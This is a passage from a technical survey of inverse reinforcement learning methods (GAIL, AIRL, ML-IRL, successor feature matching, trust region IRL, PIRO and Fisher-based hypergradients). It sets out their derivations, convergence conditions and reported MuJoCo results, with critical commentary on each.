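$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb E_\pi[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_E[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

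to which GAIL adds an entropy bonus for the policy. Each round collects trajectories, takes a gradient step on the discriminator, and takes a policy step with $\log D$ as the cost. The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move.

The discriminator replaces the reward model, but its output does not describe what the expert wants. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $\mu^\pi/(\mu^\pi+\mu^E)$, so the reward $-\log D$ shows only where the learner currently goes too rarely or too often. In the two-state example, a discriminator that sees only the state gives these rewards:

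| Learner | Discounted steps in R | Reward in L | Reward in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Behaves like the expert | 6.4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always heads for R | 9.0 | 1.53 | 0.54 |

Each row is a useful correction for that learner but would mislead any other. A new agent would go to L if it followed the last row. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a fully trained discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, which makes it unsuitable as a reward.

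Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), builds the policy's own action probability into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $D$ is the probability that the pair came from the expert. $D$ still ends at 0.5, but by then $e^f$ equals the expert's action probability, so $f$ keeps the information that $D$ loses. An unrestricted $f$ would be the log-probability reward that failed when the controls changed. Splitting $f$ lets $h$ absorb the shaping and leaves the reward in $g$. In the two-state example, the expert's action probabilities imply that $g(R)-g(L)$ and $h(R)-h(L)$ both equal 1, matching the true gaps in reward and value. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment's states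 are sufficiently connected.

Adversarial training is hard to stabilise because each player's target moves whenever the other player learns. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) trained their adversarial baselines with a gradient penalty, a decaying learning rate and a special optimiser. One baseline still averaged 249 on a simulated walker's flipping task, with a standard deviation of 231 across ten seeds. Fu and colleagues had reported that AIRL imitates about as well as GAIL, but *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* omits AIRL from its imitation results because AIRL performed poorly even after considerable tuning.

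### Maximum likelihood as a bilevel problem

That paper's own method, ML-IRL, keeps an explicit reward and has no discriminator. It states IRL as a bilevel optimisation, in which one problem has the solution of another as a constraint:

$$\max_\theta\;L(\theta)=\mathbb E_E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\langle r_\theta,\mu^\pi\rangle+H(\pi).$$

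The lower level is the inner problem at temperature 1, and the upper level measures how well its solution predicts the expert. (This $L$ is a likelihood to maximise, so it has the opposite sign from the earlier loss.)

For linear rewards, this problem is the dual of maximum entropy IRL, the problem of finding the most random policy that matches the expert's features. The two problems have the same optimal value, apart from a sign. In the two-state example, the expert's discounted entropy is 6.01, and the log-likelihood at $\theta=1$ is the expert's reward minus the soft value of L, or $6.40-12.41=-6.01$. The dual is concave, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum. The theorem covers only the expected likelihood, and the finite-sample residual described earlier can still break concavity.

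Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute $Q_k$, the soft Q-function of the current policy $\pi_k$ under the current reward.
2. Set $\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\exp Q_k(s,a)$.
3. Draw one expert trajectory and run $\pi_{k+1}$ for one trajectory.
4. Move $\theta$ by $\alpha$ times the usual gradient, estimated from these two trajectories.

If the reward were fixed, repeating the first two steps (soft policy iteration) would converge to the optimal policy. ML-IRL runs them once and then updates the reward.

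### Why the policy has to move faster

In the two-state example, one exact pass already gives the optimal policy, so the policy does not lag behind the reward. A neural network learns more slowly. Suppose the learner's log-odds of heading for R move only a tenth of the way towards their optimal value, $0.9\,\theta$, in each round. With a reward step of 0.5, starting from $\theta=0$ and a uniformly random policy, $\theta$ climbs to 3.20 after six rounds before it turns back towards 1. At that peak, the learner spends 6.36 discounted steps in R against the expert's 6.40, so the features match almost perfectly even though the reward is more than three times too large. A small gradient therefore shows a good fit only if the policy is also close to optimal for the current reward. Reducing the reward step to 0.05 lowers the peak in $\theta$ to 1.23.

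The convergence proof follows the same lag. Let $e_k$ be the largest difference between $Q_k$ and the optimal soft Q-function for $\theta_k$. Then

$$e_k\;\le\;\gamma\,e_{k-1}+2L_q\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L_q$ is the largest gradient of the reward divided by $1-\gamma$. The policy step shrinks the old error by the factor $\gamma$, and the reward step adds a new one. If no reward step is longer than $d$, the error settles below $2L_qd/(1-\gamma)$. Smaller reward steps therefore keep the policy close to optimal, and the analysis calls this arrangement two-timescale.

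In the theorem, the reward step is $\alpha_0K^{-\sigma}$ for a run of $K$ rounds. The squared gradient norm, averaged over the run, is of order $K^{-\sigma}+K^{-(1-\sigma)}$. The first term comes from the policy's lag and the second from the slow progress of the reward. They balance at $\sigma=1/2$, which gives a rate of $K^{-1/2}$, so halving the gradient norm takes 16 times as many rounds.

The proof assumes that step 1 is exact and that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with $\theta$. It also assumes that, under any policy and from any starting state, the distribution of visited states converges to a long-run distribution at a geometric rate. A robot that can fall over and never get up violates this last assumption unless the simulator resets it. For nonlinear rewards, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a stationary point.

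### What the experiments measured

The implementation replaces steps 1 and 2 with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. It trains SAC for 10 episodes before each reward update, starting from the previous networks, so "single-loop" here means a short, warm-started inner loop. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, a Hopper run of a million steps contains only about 100 reward updates.

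The paper tested ML-IRL on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with one expert trajectory per task:

| Task | GAIL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state reward | ML-IRL, state-action reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
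| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

Behavioural cloning scored below 800 on every task. ML-IRL clearly beat GAIL, but its lead over f-IRL, another single-loop method, was 1% to 3% on every task except Ant, where it was 9%. Most of these gaps are smaller than the standard deviation across seeds, and with ten trajectories f-IRL scored higher on Hopper and Humanoid. None of the baselines solves the inner problem fully, so the experiments don't show how much time the single loop saves.

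The transfer test is more informative about the reward. Rewards learned from a four-legged robot were used to train a version with two disabled legs. The state-only ML-IRL reward scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL, 130 for AIRL and 320 for the true reward. Running ML-IRL directly on the disabled robot with the old demonstrations scored 222. The learned ML-IRL reward therefore transfers better than those from f-IRL and AIRL, but its score is about 40% lower than the true reward's.

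### Large state spaces

In *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) extend the method to the kind of model Rust estimated. They drop the residual from the finite-sample likelihood, which restores concavity for linear rewards. They also allow an error of up to $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ in every Q-value. This adds a term of that order to the rate, and the term does not shrink with more rounds.

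Even at the global optimum, the theory guarantees recovery of the policy but not the reward, unless the analyst already knows one action's reward in every state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's bound requires 738 trajectories to come within 1 of the best log-likelihood with 95% confidence. That number is optimistic because the proof assumes the analyst chose the fitted reward before seeing the data.

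The constants in the convergence bound also grow with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For the robot-arm grid with 64 million states and five actions, this factor is about 18,000, so the theory is weakest on large problems, where users most need a single loop. For these problems, Zeng and colleagues rely on experiments. With five expert trajectories, ML-IRL with a state-action reward outperformed f-IRL by 1% to 6% on four of the five MuJoCo tasks.

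### Learning from a log with a world model

The offline version replaces the simulator with a world model, a set of neural networks trained on logged transitions to predict the next state. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty $U(s,a)$ to the reward wherever the model is uncertain, so that the policy avoids states and actions the log does not cover. The policy and reward updates then alternate as before, using the model in place of the simulator.

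Their main statistical result is that the transition data need to cover only the state-action pairs the expert visits. The objective the algorithm maximises differs from the likelihood by at most a constant times the model's average error on those pairs. But both the objective and the likelihood use a policy that is optimal in the learned model with the penalty included. The result therefore concerns how well the fit predicts the expert's actions, and the fit recovers the true reward only if the expert also planned with that model and penalty.

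A real expert acted without the penalty. If the penalty lowers the reward in R by 0.3 in the two-state example, the fit returns $\theta=1.3$ to compensate. An agent that later uses this reward without the penalty heads for R with probability 0.763 instead of 0.711.

The experiments used D4RL, a public collection of logged robot data, with 5,000 expert demonstrations. Offline ML-IRL won all six comparisons on Half-Cheetah and Walker. On Half-Cheetah, it scored 7,641 with transitions from a mediocre policy and 11,231 when the log also contained expert data. Cloning scored 4,472 and the expert scored 12,175. Offline ML-IRL lost all three comparisons on Hopper, two of them narrowly. In the third, which used the mediocre data, it scored 2,453, while ValueDICE, an offline imitation method, scored 3,073. Zeng and colleagues also used a learned reward to label a different log of the same robots and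 got similar scores. This tests whether the reward works on new data, but not whether it works when the dynamics change.

### Neural-network rewards and the global optimum

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, drop the assumption of accurate policy evaluation. Their reward and Q-function are two-layer networks of width $m$, and a single gradient update of the Q-network precedes each reward step. The four guarantees compare as follows:

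| Version | Policy step it assumes | Average squared gradient | When the optimum is global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | exact Q-function of the current policy | $K^{-1/2}$ | linear reward |
| Large state spaces, 2024 | Q-values within $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ | $K^{-1/2}+\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ | linear reward |
| Offline, 2023 | Q-values within $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ in the learned model | $K^{-1/2}+\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ | linear reward, for the learned model |
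| Wide networks, 2025 | one update of the Q-network | $K^{-1/8}$ plus a width error | as $m$ goes to infinity |

Ignoring constants, it takes 100 reward steps to bring the average squared gradient down to 0.1 at the first rate and 100 million at the last. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a nested variant that makes about $k$ Q-updates before the $k$th reward step. It needs about 10,000 reward steps and 50 million Q-updates in total. In theory, then, the single loop saves no Q-updates and needs many more trajectories.

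The proof of global optimality relies on a very wide network being almost linear in its weights near their starting values. However, the paper divides the network's output by its width $m$ and keeps the Q-network's weights within a distance $B$ of their start, so no Q-value can move by more than $B/\sqrt m$. With $B$ fixed, the network can learn less as it gets wider. Letting $B$ grow with $\sqrt m$ would restore its flexibility, but the error term $B^{3/2}m^{-1/2}$ would then grow too. Dividing the output by $\sqrt m$ instead, as is usual in such analyses, would avoid the problem, but the theorem as written has little bearing on useful networks.

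The experiments again trained SAC for 10 episodes per reward step. They used robots with continuous actions, while the theorem covers only finite action sets. The method reached between 83% and 99.5% of the expert's return on four tasks, averaged over three seeds.

### Matching features without a reward model

When the reward is linear in known features, the reward player's best reply to the current policy can be computed without training. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one that best separates the expert from the learner points in the direction of the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. Jain and colleagues use this difference directly as the reward weights.

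Their method, successor feature matching, trains a network to predict $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of features after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is a Q-function with a feature vector in place of the reward. Multiplying it by the current gap gives the Q-values for the policy step, so the method needs neither a reward network nor a separate value network. The learner's feature expectations come from stored transitions through the identity

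$$\mathbb E[\psi^\pi(s_0)]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\psi^\pi(s)-\gamma\,\psi^\pi(s')\big],$$

where $\psi^\pi(s)$ averages over the policy's actions. The transitions may come from older policies, provided the average weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With fixed features, the whole procedure is gradient descent on the squared gap, and there is no second player to destabilise it.

Successor feature matching does not leave the user with a reward. Its weights are only the latest gap between the expert and the learner, which vanishes when the method succeeds. In the two-state example, the weight on R is 1.90 for the coin-flipping learner, $-2.60$ for one that always heads for R, and 0 for one that matches the expert. ML-IRL instead multiplies each gap by its step size and adds it to a running total, $\theta$. A user of successor feature matching who needs to predict behaviour in a changed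 environment therefore has no reward to optimise there.

The method works well for imitation alone. Jain and colleagues tested it on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration each and no record of the expert's actions. Its mean normalised return was 16% higher than the best competitor's, and it scored highest on six tasks. On the running task for a four-legged robot, it scored 672, while the two adversarial methods trained with the same policy optimiser scored 434 and 289. With a weaker optimiser, it scored 706 and they scored 107 and 94. It did worse than both on Cheetah Run, a two-legged running task, where it scored 649 and they scored about 780.

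The choice of features now serves much of the purpose that the reward class served before. The best features overall came from a network trained to predict the next state. On the four-legged running task, the score fell from 672 to 357 with random features and to 118 with features trained to predict the action between two states.

The learner also still has to find the states the expert visited. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove this exploration problem in theory, and they suggest combining it with expert resets.

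## Correcting the reward step for a partly trained policy

ML-IRL keeps its reward steps small so that the policy never falls far behind the reward. Some lag remains, and it biases every reward gradient. With a linear reward, the computed gradient differs from the correct one by

$$\langle\phi,\mu^{\pi_\theta}\rangle-\langle\phi,\mu^{\pi}\rangle,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the learner has and $\pi_\theta$ is the optimal one for the current reward. In the two-state example, this bias misled the implementer who kept the coin-flipping policy at $\theta=0.95$, whose gradient was 1.90 instead of 0.08.

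Adversarial methods have the same problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that AIRL's discriminator follows the maximum causal entropy gradient if the policy's transitions are consistent with those the current reward implies. A policy that lags behind the reward does not meet this condition. Convergence proofs often handle the resulting bias by assumption. For example, the proof in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the bias vanishes as the learned Q-function approaches the optimum.

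### Finding the reward that fits the policy

Instead of training the policy until it suits the new reward, Diwan and colleagues look for a reward that the partly trained policy already suits. Their method, trust region IRL, works at temperature 1 and maximises

$$H(\pi)-c\;\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\pi\,\|\,\mu^E),$$

where $c$ sets how much matching the expert counts against randomness. As $c$ grows, the solution approaches that of maximum causal entropy IRL. At the solution, the reward is $c\log(\mu^E/\mu^\pi)$. Since this depends on the very policy it should produce, the learner moves towards it gradually:

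$$\tilde r=(1-\alpha)\,r_i+\alpha\,c\,\log\frac{\mu^E}{\mu^{\pi_i}}.$$

This is a function-space update, because it changes the reward's value at each state-action pair directly instead of changing parameters. Diwan and colleagues rework a proof by Arenz and colleagues that the update moves in an improving direction. The proof does not establish how large a step can be before it overshoots.

The policy step then maximises $\tilde r$ plus entropy, with a penalty $\eta$ on the KL divergence from the old policy $\pi_i$. Here $\eta$ is the Lagrange multiplier of a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move. Writing out the divergence gives

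$$H(\pi)+\mathbb E_\pi[\tilde r]-\eta\,\mathbb E_\pi[\log\pi-\log\pi_i]=(1+\eta)\,H(\pi)+\mathbb E_\pi[\tilde r+\eta\log\pi_i],$$

where the expectations are discounted sums. Dividing by $1+\eta$ leaves an ordinary entropy-regularised problem. The locally trained policy is therefore the global optimum for the reward $(\tilde r+\eta\log\pi_i)/(1+\eta)$.

If $\pi_i$ was optimal for $r_i$, the soft Bellman equation says that $\log\pi_i$ equals $r_i$ plus potential shaping, which has no effect on the policy. Dropping the shaping gives

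$$r_{i+1}=\frac{\tilde r+\eta\,r_i}{1+\eta}=(1-\alpha')\,r_i+\alpha'c\,\log\frac{\mu^E}{\mu^{\pi_i}},\qquad\alpha'=\frac{\alpha}{1+\eta}.$$

The policy is thus exactly optimal for a smaller reward step in the same direction. A step of 0.5 with a multiplier of 4 becomes a step of 0.1. The algorithm is:

1. Start with zero reward and a uniformly random policy, which is optimal for it.
2. Run the policy and estimate $\log(\mu^E/\mu^{\pi_i})$.
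3. Form $\tilde r$ with the full step $\alpha$.
4. Improve the policy on $\tilde r$ within the trust region, and note the multiplier $\eta$.
5. Record the reward with the smaller step $\alpha/(1+\eta)$, and return to step 2.

In the two-state example with $c=100$, $\alpha=0.5$ and a log-ratio that depends only on the state, the first full step makes R worth 39 more than L. If the learner solved the inner problem for that reward, it would go to R every time, and the next full step would make R worth 62 less than L. With a multiplier of 60, the recorded advantage of R is 0.64 after one round, 0.85 after two and 0.93 after three, and it settles at 0.99. It stops short of the true value of 1 because $c$ is finite. With $c=10$, it would settle at 0.88.

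The derivation doesn't depend on the log-ratio, so the learner can shorten a feature-matching step for a linear reward in the same way. For example, if the learner proposes moving $\theta$ from 0 to 0.95 and trains its policy with a multiplier of 4, the resulting policy is optimal for $\theta=0.19$.

### How well trust region IRL works

In continuous environments, a classifier like GAIL's discriminator estimates the log-ratio. The reward becomes a weighted sum of all the classifiers so far, so Diwan and colleagues store roughly the last 100 and fit one network to the older part of the sum. They tested two versions of the policy step. One fixes $\eta$ in advance, as the theorem allows. The other keeps the policy within the trust region in every state and uses the largest multiplier it finds, which departs from the theorem.

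They tested both versions on five MuJoCo tasks, a quadruped robot, and a humanoid that had to learn to walk and run from motion-capture data without recorded actions. They ran each method with 20 seeds per task. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the second version averaged 0.79 over the middle half of runs, and the first averaged 0.63. GAIL was the best baseline at 0.33, followed by LSIQ (a Q-function method) at 0.18 and AIRL at 0.17. The advertised 2.4-fold gain is the second version's score divided by GAIL's.

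That ratio overstates the method's advantage. The aggregate leaves out successor feature matching, which Diwan and colleagues ran separately on the MuJoCo tasks. Trust region IRL averaged 0.90 there, 1.4 times as high as successor feature matching's 0.64. They did not test ML-IRL or f-IRL, which had both clearly beaten GAIL in earlier experiments. The ablations are more convincing. GAIL with the same trust-region policy step did poorly, and so did a version that kept the stored classifiers but skipped the reward correction.

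To test the reward itself, they froze it and trained new policies from scratch, first in the original environment and then with changed dynamics. These runs used a variant whose reward is linear in learned features:

| Task | During the fit | New policy, same dynamics | New policy, changed dynamics | AIRL, changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze (flipped) | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
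| Ant (front legs disabled) | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Half-Cheetah (headwind) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Half-Cheetah (Mars gravity) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested | not tested |

The rewards transfer far better than AIRL's, but on Ant the score falls from 0.91 in the fit to 0.63 for a new policy trained on the recorded reward. By the theorem, each policy should be the global optimum of its recorded reward, so a well-trained new policy should match the score from the fit. Either the recorded reward does not quite fit the policy, or the new training run failed to optimise it.

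The estimated density ratio is an obvious possible source of error. A classifier's logit equals the log-ratio only with unlimited data and perfect training. Where the expert's and learner's data do not overlap, the true ratio is infinite or undefined, and the logit depends mostly on how the network was regularised. Diwan and colleagues recovered the expert's policy exactly in a grid world where they could compute the true ratio. On Ant, their method's return stayed stable as they varied the number of classifier updates per policy update from 0.1 to 20, while GAIL was highly sensitive to this number. Moderate errors in the ratio may do limited damage because the policy's visits shift to offset them. In the two-state example, a constant error of 0.1 in the log-ratio changes the fitted advantage of R by about 0.14.

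The correction also costs something. On Ant, a million steps took 82 seconds with 100 stored classifiers, compared with 51 seconds for GAIL.

### Limiting how far the reward moves

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, put the trust region on the reward instead. They start from ML-IRL's log-likelihood $\ell(\theta)$, the expert's reward minus the soft value of the starting state. Evaluating it at a new $\theta$ requires a new inner solve. Chen and colleagues replace the soft value by the current policy's value under the new reward, which gives a surrogate $\tilde\ell(\theta)$. At the current parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the two functions have the same value and slope, provided the policy is optimal there. Elsewhere the surrogate is too high, because the old policy earns less than the best policy for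 the new reward. They bound the excess:

$$\ell(\theta)\ge\tilde\ell(\theta)-C\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest change in the reward at any state-action pair. The constant $C$ is at least $2|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, and it grows with the number of actions, the size of the rewards and the fourth power of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. The right-hand side touches $\ell$ at $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and never exceeds it. Any $\theta$ that raises the right-hand side therefore raises the likelihood too. Statisticians call this scheme minorise-maximise, and repeating it gives a likelihood that never falls.

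However, maximizing this bound never changes the reward. A change of at most $\delta$ in the reward can raise the surrogate by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, but the penalty is $C\delta$, and $C$ is always larger than $2/(1-\gamma)$. The best choice is therefore to stay at $\theta_{\text{old}}$. On CartPole with a discount of 0.9, the largest possible gain is $20\delta$ and the penalty is about $111{,}374\,\delta$. Chen and colleagues' method scored 19.1 with this constant and 313.6 with an adaptive one. Random actions score about 22 on CartPole in Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

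The minorise-maximise idea is sound. Because the surrogate and the likelihood have the same slope, the excess grows with the square of the reward change, and a quadratic penalty would be enough. In the two-state example, starting from $\theta=0$, the excess is at most $1.01\,\theta^2$. The lower bound is then $\ell(0)+1.90\,\theta-1.01\,\theta^2$, which is largest at $\theta=0.94$, so a single step gets close to the true value of 1.

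The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), alternates SAC training with gradient steps on the surrogate. It penalises the root of the summed squared reward changes on sampled data, and raises or lowers the penalty's weight to keep that quantity near a target. This gives up the guarantee. With one expert trajectory per task (ten for the pen task), PIRO got these average returns over five runs:

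| Task | ML-IRL | Best other baseline | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,383 | 3,590 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 5,573 | 1,848 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Walker | 4,795 | 4,158 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 3,316 | 3,536 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| Half-Cheetah | 11,873 | 9,645 | 12,587 | 12,266 |
| Ant in a large maze | 0.3 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | −251 | 44 | 254 | 1,063 |

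On the first five tasks, PIRO beat ML-IRL by 1% to 18%, and its lead was much larger on the maze and pen tasks. Each PIRO iteration took about as long as an ML-IRL iteration. Comparisons with the other baselines are less reliable. For example, f-IRL scored 244 on Walker here but 4,464 in the original ML-IRL experiments, even though Chen and colleagues say they reused the demonstrations from those experiments.

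The source of PIRO's gains over ML-IRL is also unclear. With the listed settings, PIRO takes one reward gradient step per round. At the start of that step, the reward has not changed, so the penalty is zero and its gradient is undefined. If the settings are complete, the penalty has no effect, and PIRO reduces to the same alternation as ML-IRL.

### Differentiating through the policy

The chain rule offers a third approach, which is to calculate how the policy would respond to a change in the reward. Let $\omega$ be the policy's parameters, $G(\omega,\theta)=-\langle r_\theta,\mu^{\pi_\omega}\rangle-\beta H(\pi_\omega)$ the inner loss, and $N(\omega)$ the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. At the inner optimum $\omega^*(\theta)$, the slope $\nabla_\omega G$ is zero. Differentiating this condition, as differentiable planners do, gives the policy's response $\partial\omega^*/\partial\theta=-(\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}G)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\omega\theta}G$.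 Applying the chain rule to $N(\omega^*(\theta))$ then gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_\theta N=-\big(\nabla^2_{\omega\theta}G\big)^\top\big(\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}G\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\omega N.$$

The expensive part is the inverse of the Hessian $\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}G$, which has 100 million entries for a policy with 10,000 parameters.

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Hypergradient Descent*, avoid computing the Hessian in problems where the inner task is fitting a statistical model. They replace it with the Fisher information matrix, which requires only first derivatives. In IRL, the policy generates its own data, so their argument does not carry over directly. Sevriukov and colleagues prove that the Hessian still equals $\beta F$ at the optimum, where

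$$F=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(a_t\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(a_t\mid s_t)^\top\Big].$$

Their proof assumes that the policy reproduces a model of whole trajectories exactly, which random dynamics generally prevent. A weaker assumption is enough. For any policy, the shortfall from the best inner value is

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

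and for a small change in $\omega$, the KL divergence is half the squared change as measured by the Fisher matrix. The identity therefore holds whenever the policy class contains the soft-optimal policy.

To save memory, Sevriukov and colleagues never build $F$. They process the vectors $\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega$ one at a time and keep a sketch, a small matrix that preserves the vectors' main directions. For 10,000 parameters, a sketch with 64 rows holds 640,000 numbers, while $F$ would hold 100 million. They also add a damping term $\lambda$ to the diagonal because the matrix is often nearly singular.

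But this correction is unnecessary if the inner problem is solved, because the ordinary feature difference is then already the exact gradient, as Chen and colleagues restate. In the two-state example, let $\omega$ be the log-odds of heading for R. At $\theta=0$, the Hessian is 2.5, the mixed derivative is $-2.25$ and $\nabla_\omega N$ is $-2.11$, so the hypergradient is $-1.90$. This is the feature-matching gradient with its sign reversed, since $N$ is a loss. The two can differ with a finite sample from random dynamics, because the hypergradient then follows the sample likelihood instead of the min-max objective.

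The Fisher formula doesn't correct for a partly trained policy either. Suppose the policy has a separate parameter for each action in each state and visits every state the expert visits. The inverse Fisher matrix then turns the mixed derivative into advantages, which measure how much each action raises the future feature totals above the policy's average. The sum of these advantages along the expert's path equals the expert's feature expectations minus the current policy's, so the coin-flipping learner at $\theta=0.95$ would get 1.90 again.

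A related formula does remove most of the bias. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) studies objectives that contain a minimum or maximum, as the min-max form of IRL does. It shows that differentiating through the solver gives an error close to the square of the ordinary gradient's error. In effect, this adds a correction to the estimated feature expectation, equal to the remaining slope of the inner objective times the policy's sensitivity to the reward. For the coin-flipping learner, the slope is 2.14 and the sensitivity is 0.9, so the estimate rises from 4.5 to 6.42. The gradient changes from 1.90 to $-0.03$, close to the correct value of 0.08. The sensitivity must also be accurate, which is hard to achieve in a deep reinforcement learning run with many noisy steps.

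Sevriukov and colleagues compared their method with ML-IRL on CartPole and on a linear-quadratic regulator, a control task with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Every method had 24 hours. They then trained a new policy on each learned reward:

| Measure | ML-IRL | Full Fisher matrix | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: seconds per reward update | 510 | 1,464 | 1,132 |
| CartPole: negative log-likelihood of expert actions | 331 | 282 | 183 |
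| Linear-quadratic: seconds per reward update | 54 | 1,038 | about 1,000 |
| Linear-quadratic: negative log-likelihood of expert actions | 248 | 285 | 252 |
| Linear-quadratic: return (expert −23) | −25 | −37 | −29 |
| Linear-quadratic: rank correlation with true returns | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

All three methods reached the maximum return on CartPole. On the linear-quadratic task, the sketch reduced peak memory by up to a factor of 1.31 and came close to ML-IRL's return with fewer than 90 reward updates, compared with about 1,600 for ML-IRL. This does not show that the Fisher matrix helped, because the Fisher methods also train the policy much longer before each update, and the experiment did not test the ordinary feature difference with equally long training.

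### When the conditions fail

| Method | Conditions for an exact result | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region IRL | old policy optimal for the old reward, new policy optimal within the trust region, one multiplier for all states, correct density ratio | the recorded reward no longer fits the policy |
| Trust region reward optimisation | policy optimal before each reward step, penalty large enough | the likelihood can fall |
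| Fisher hypergradient | policy optimal and within the policy class, no damping or sketching error | the gradient keeps the policy's bias and gains errors from the approximation |

Only trust region IRL avoids solving the inner problem before each reward step. The other two methods assume the policy is already optimal, but in practice both use one that is not.

*Will Bilevel Optimizers Benefit from Loops* (2022) bounds the squared error of the hypergradient by a sum of two terms, one for the error in the inner solution and one for the error in the linear system. Solving the Fisher system precisely is therefore wasted effort while the policy is still poor. *Analyzing Inexact Hypergradients for Bilevel Learning* (2023) gives an error bound that a user can compute without knowing the exact solution, and could use to decide when to stop training the policy. But the bound requires an inner loss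 that curves upwards by at least a known amount in every direction, and the loss for a neural-network policy rarely does.

In trust region IRL, errors carry over between rounds. Suppose the current policy is optimal for $r_i+d$ instead of the recorded $r_i$. By the same algebra as before, an exact policy step then gives a policy that is optimal for $r_{i+1}+\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}d$. With a multiplier of $\eta=4$, a fifth of the mismatch disappears in each round, but with $\eta=60$, less than 2% does. If every round adds the same error $e$, the total approaches $(1+\eta)e$. A tighter trust region makes each policy step easier to solve accurately, but the remaining errors take more rounds to fade.

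## Starting the learner from states the expert visited

Smaller or corrected reward steps let a learner use a partly trained policy, but they don't help that policy find good states. In the tree that Swamy and colleagues use to prove their exponential lower bound, a learner that always starts at the root has to try nearly every branch. The demonstrations contain a route to good states. If the simulator can start from any state, the learner can use expert resets, which begin its rollouts at states along that route.

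Suppose the tree has two actions and 20 levels, with the reward on the expert's leaf. The learner starts in the expert's last state before the leaf and tries each action once to find which leads to the reward. It then starts one step earlier, tries both actions there, and finishes with the action it already found. Working back to the root this way takes 40 attempts, while searching from the root could take about a million. At each step the learner only has to choose between two actions in one state, because it already knows what to do afterwards.

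### Policy search by dynamic programming

This backward procedure is older than its use in IRL. Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues (2003), in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, described it for problems with a known reward. The user supplies a baseline distribution $\mu_t$ for each time step, which is a guess at where a good policy would be at that time. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm picks

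$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu_t}\big[V_{\pi',\,\pi_{t+1},\dots,\pi_{T-1}}(s)\big],$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of allowed policies. $V$ is the total reward from $s$, divided by $T$, for an agent that uses $\pi'$ once and then the policies already chosen. With two actions, this is a classification problem. The learner samples states from $\mu_t$, estimates the return of each action by rollouts, labels each state with the better action, and weights it by the difference in return.

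For rewards between 0 and 1, suppose every step comes within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum. Then for any reference policy in the class,

$$V_\pi(s_0)\;\ge\;V_{\text{ref}}(s_0)-T\varepsilon-T\,d(\mu,\mu_{\text{ref}}),$$

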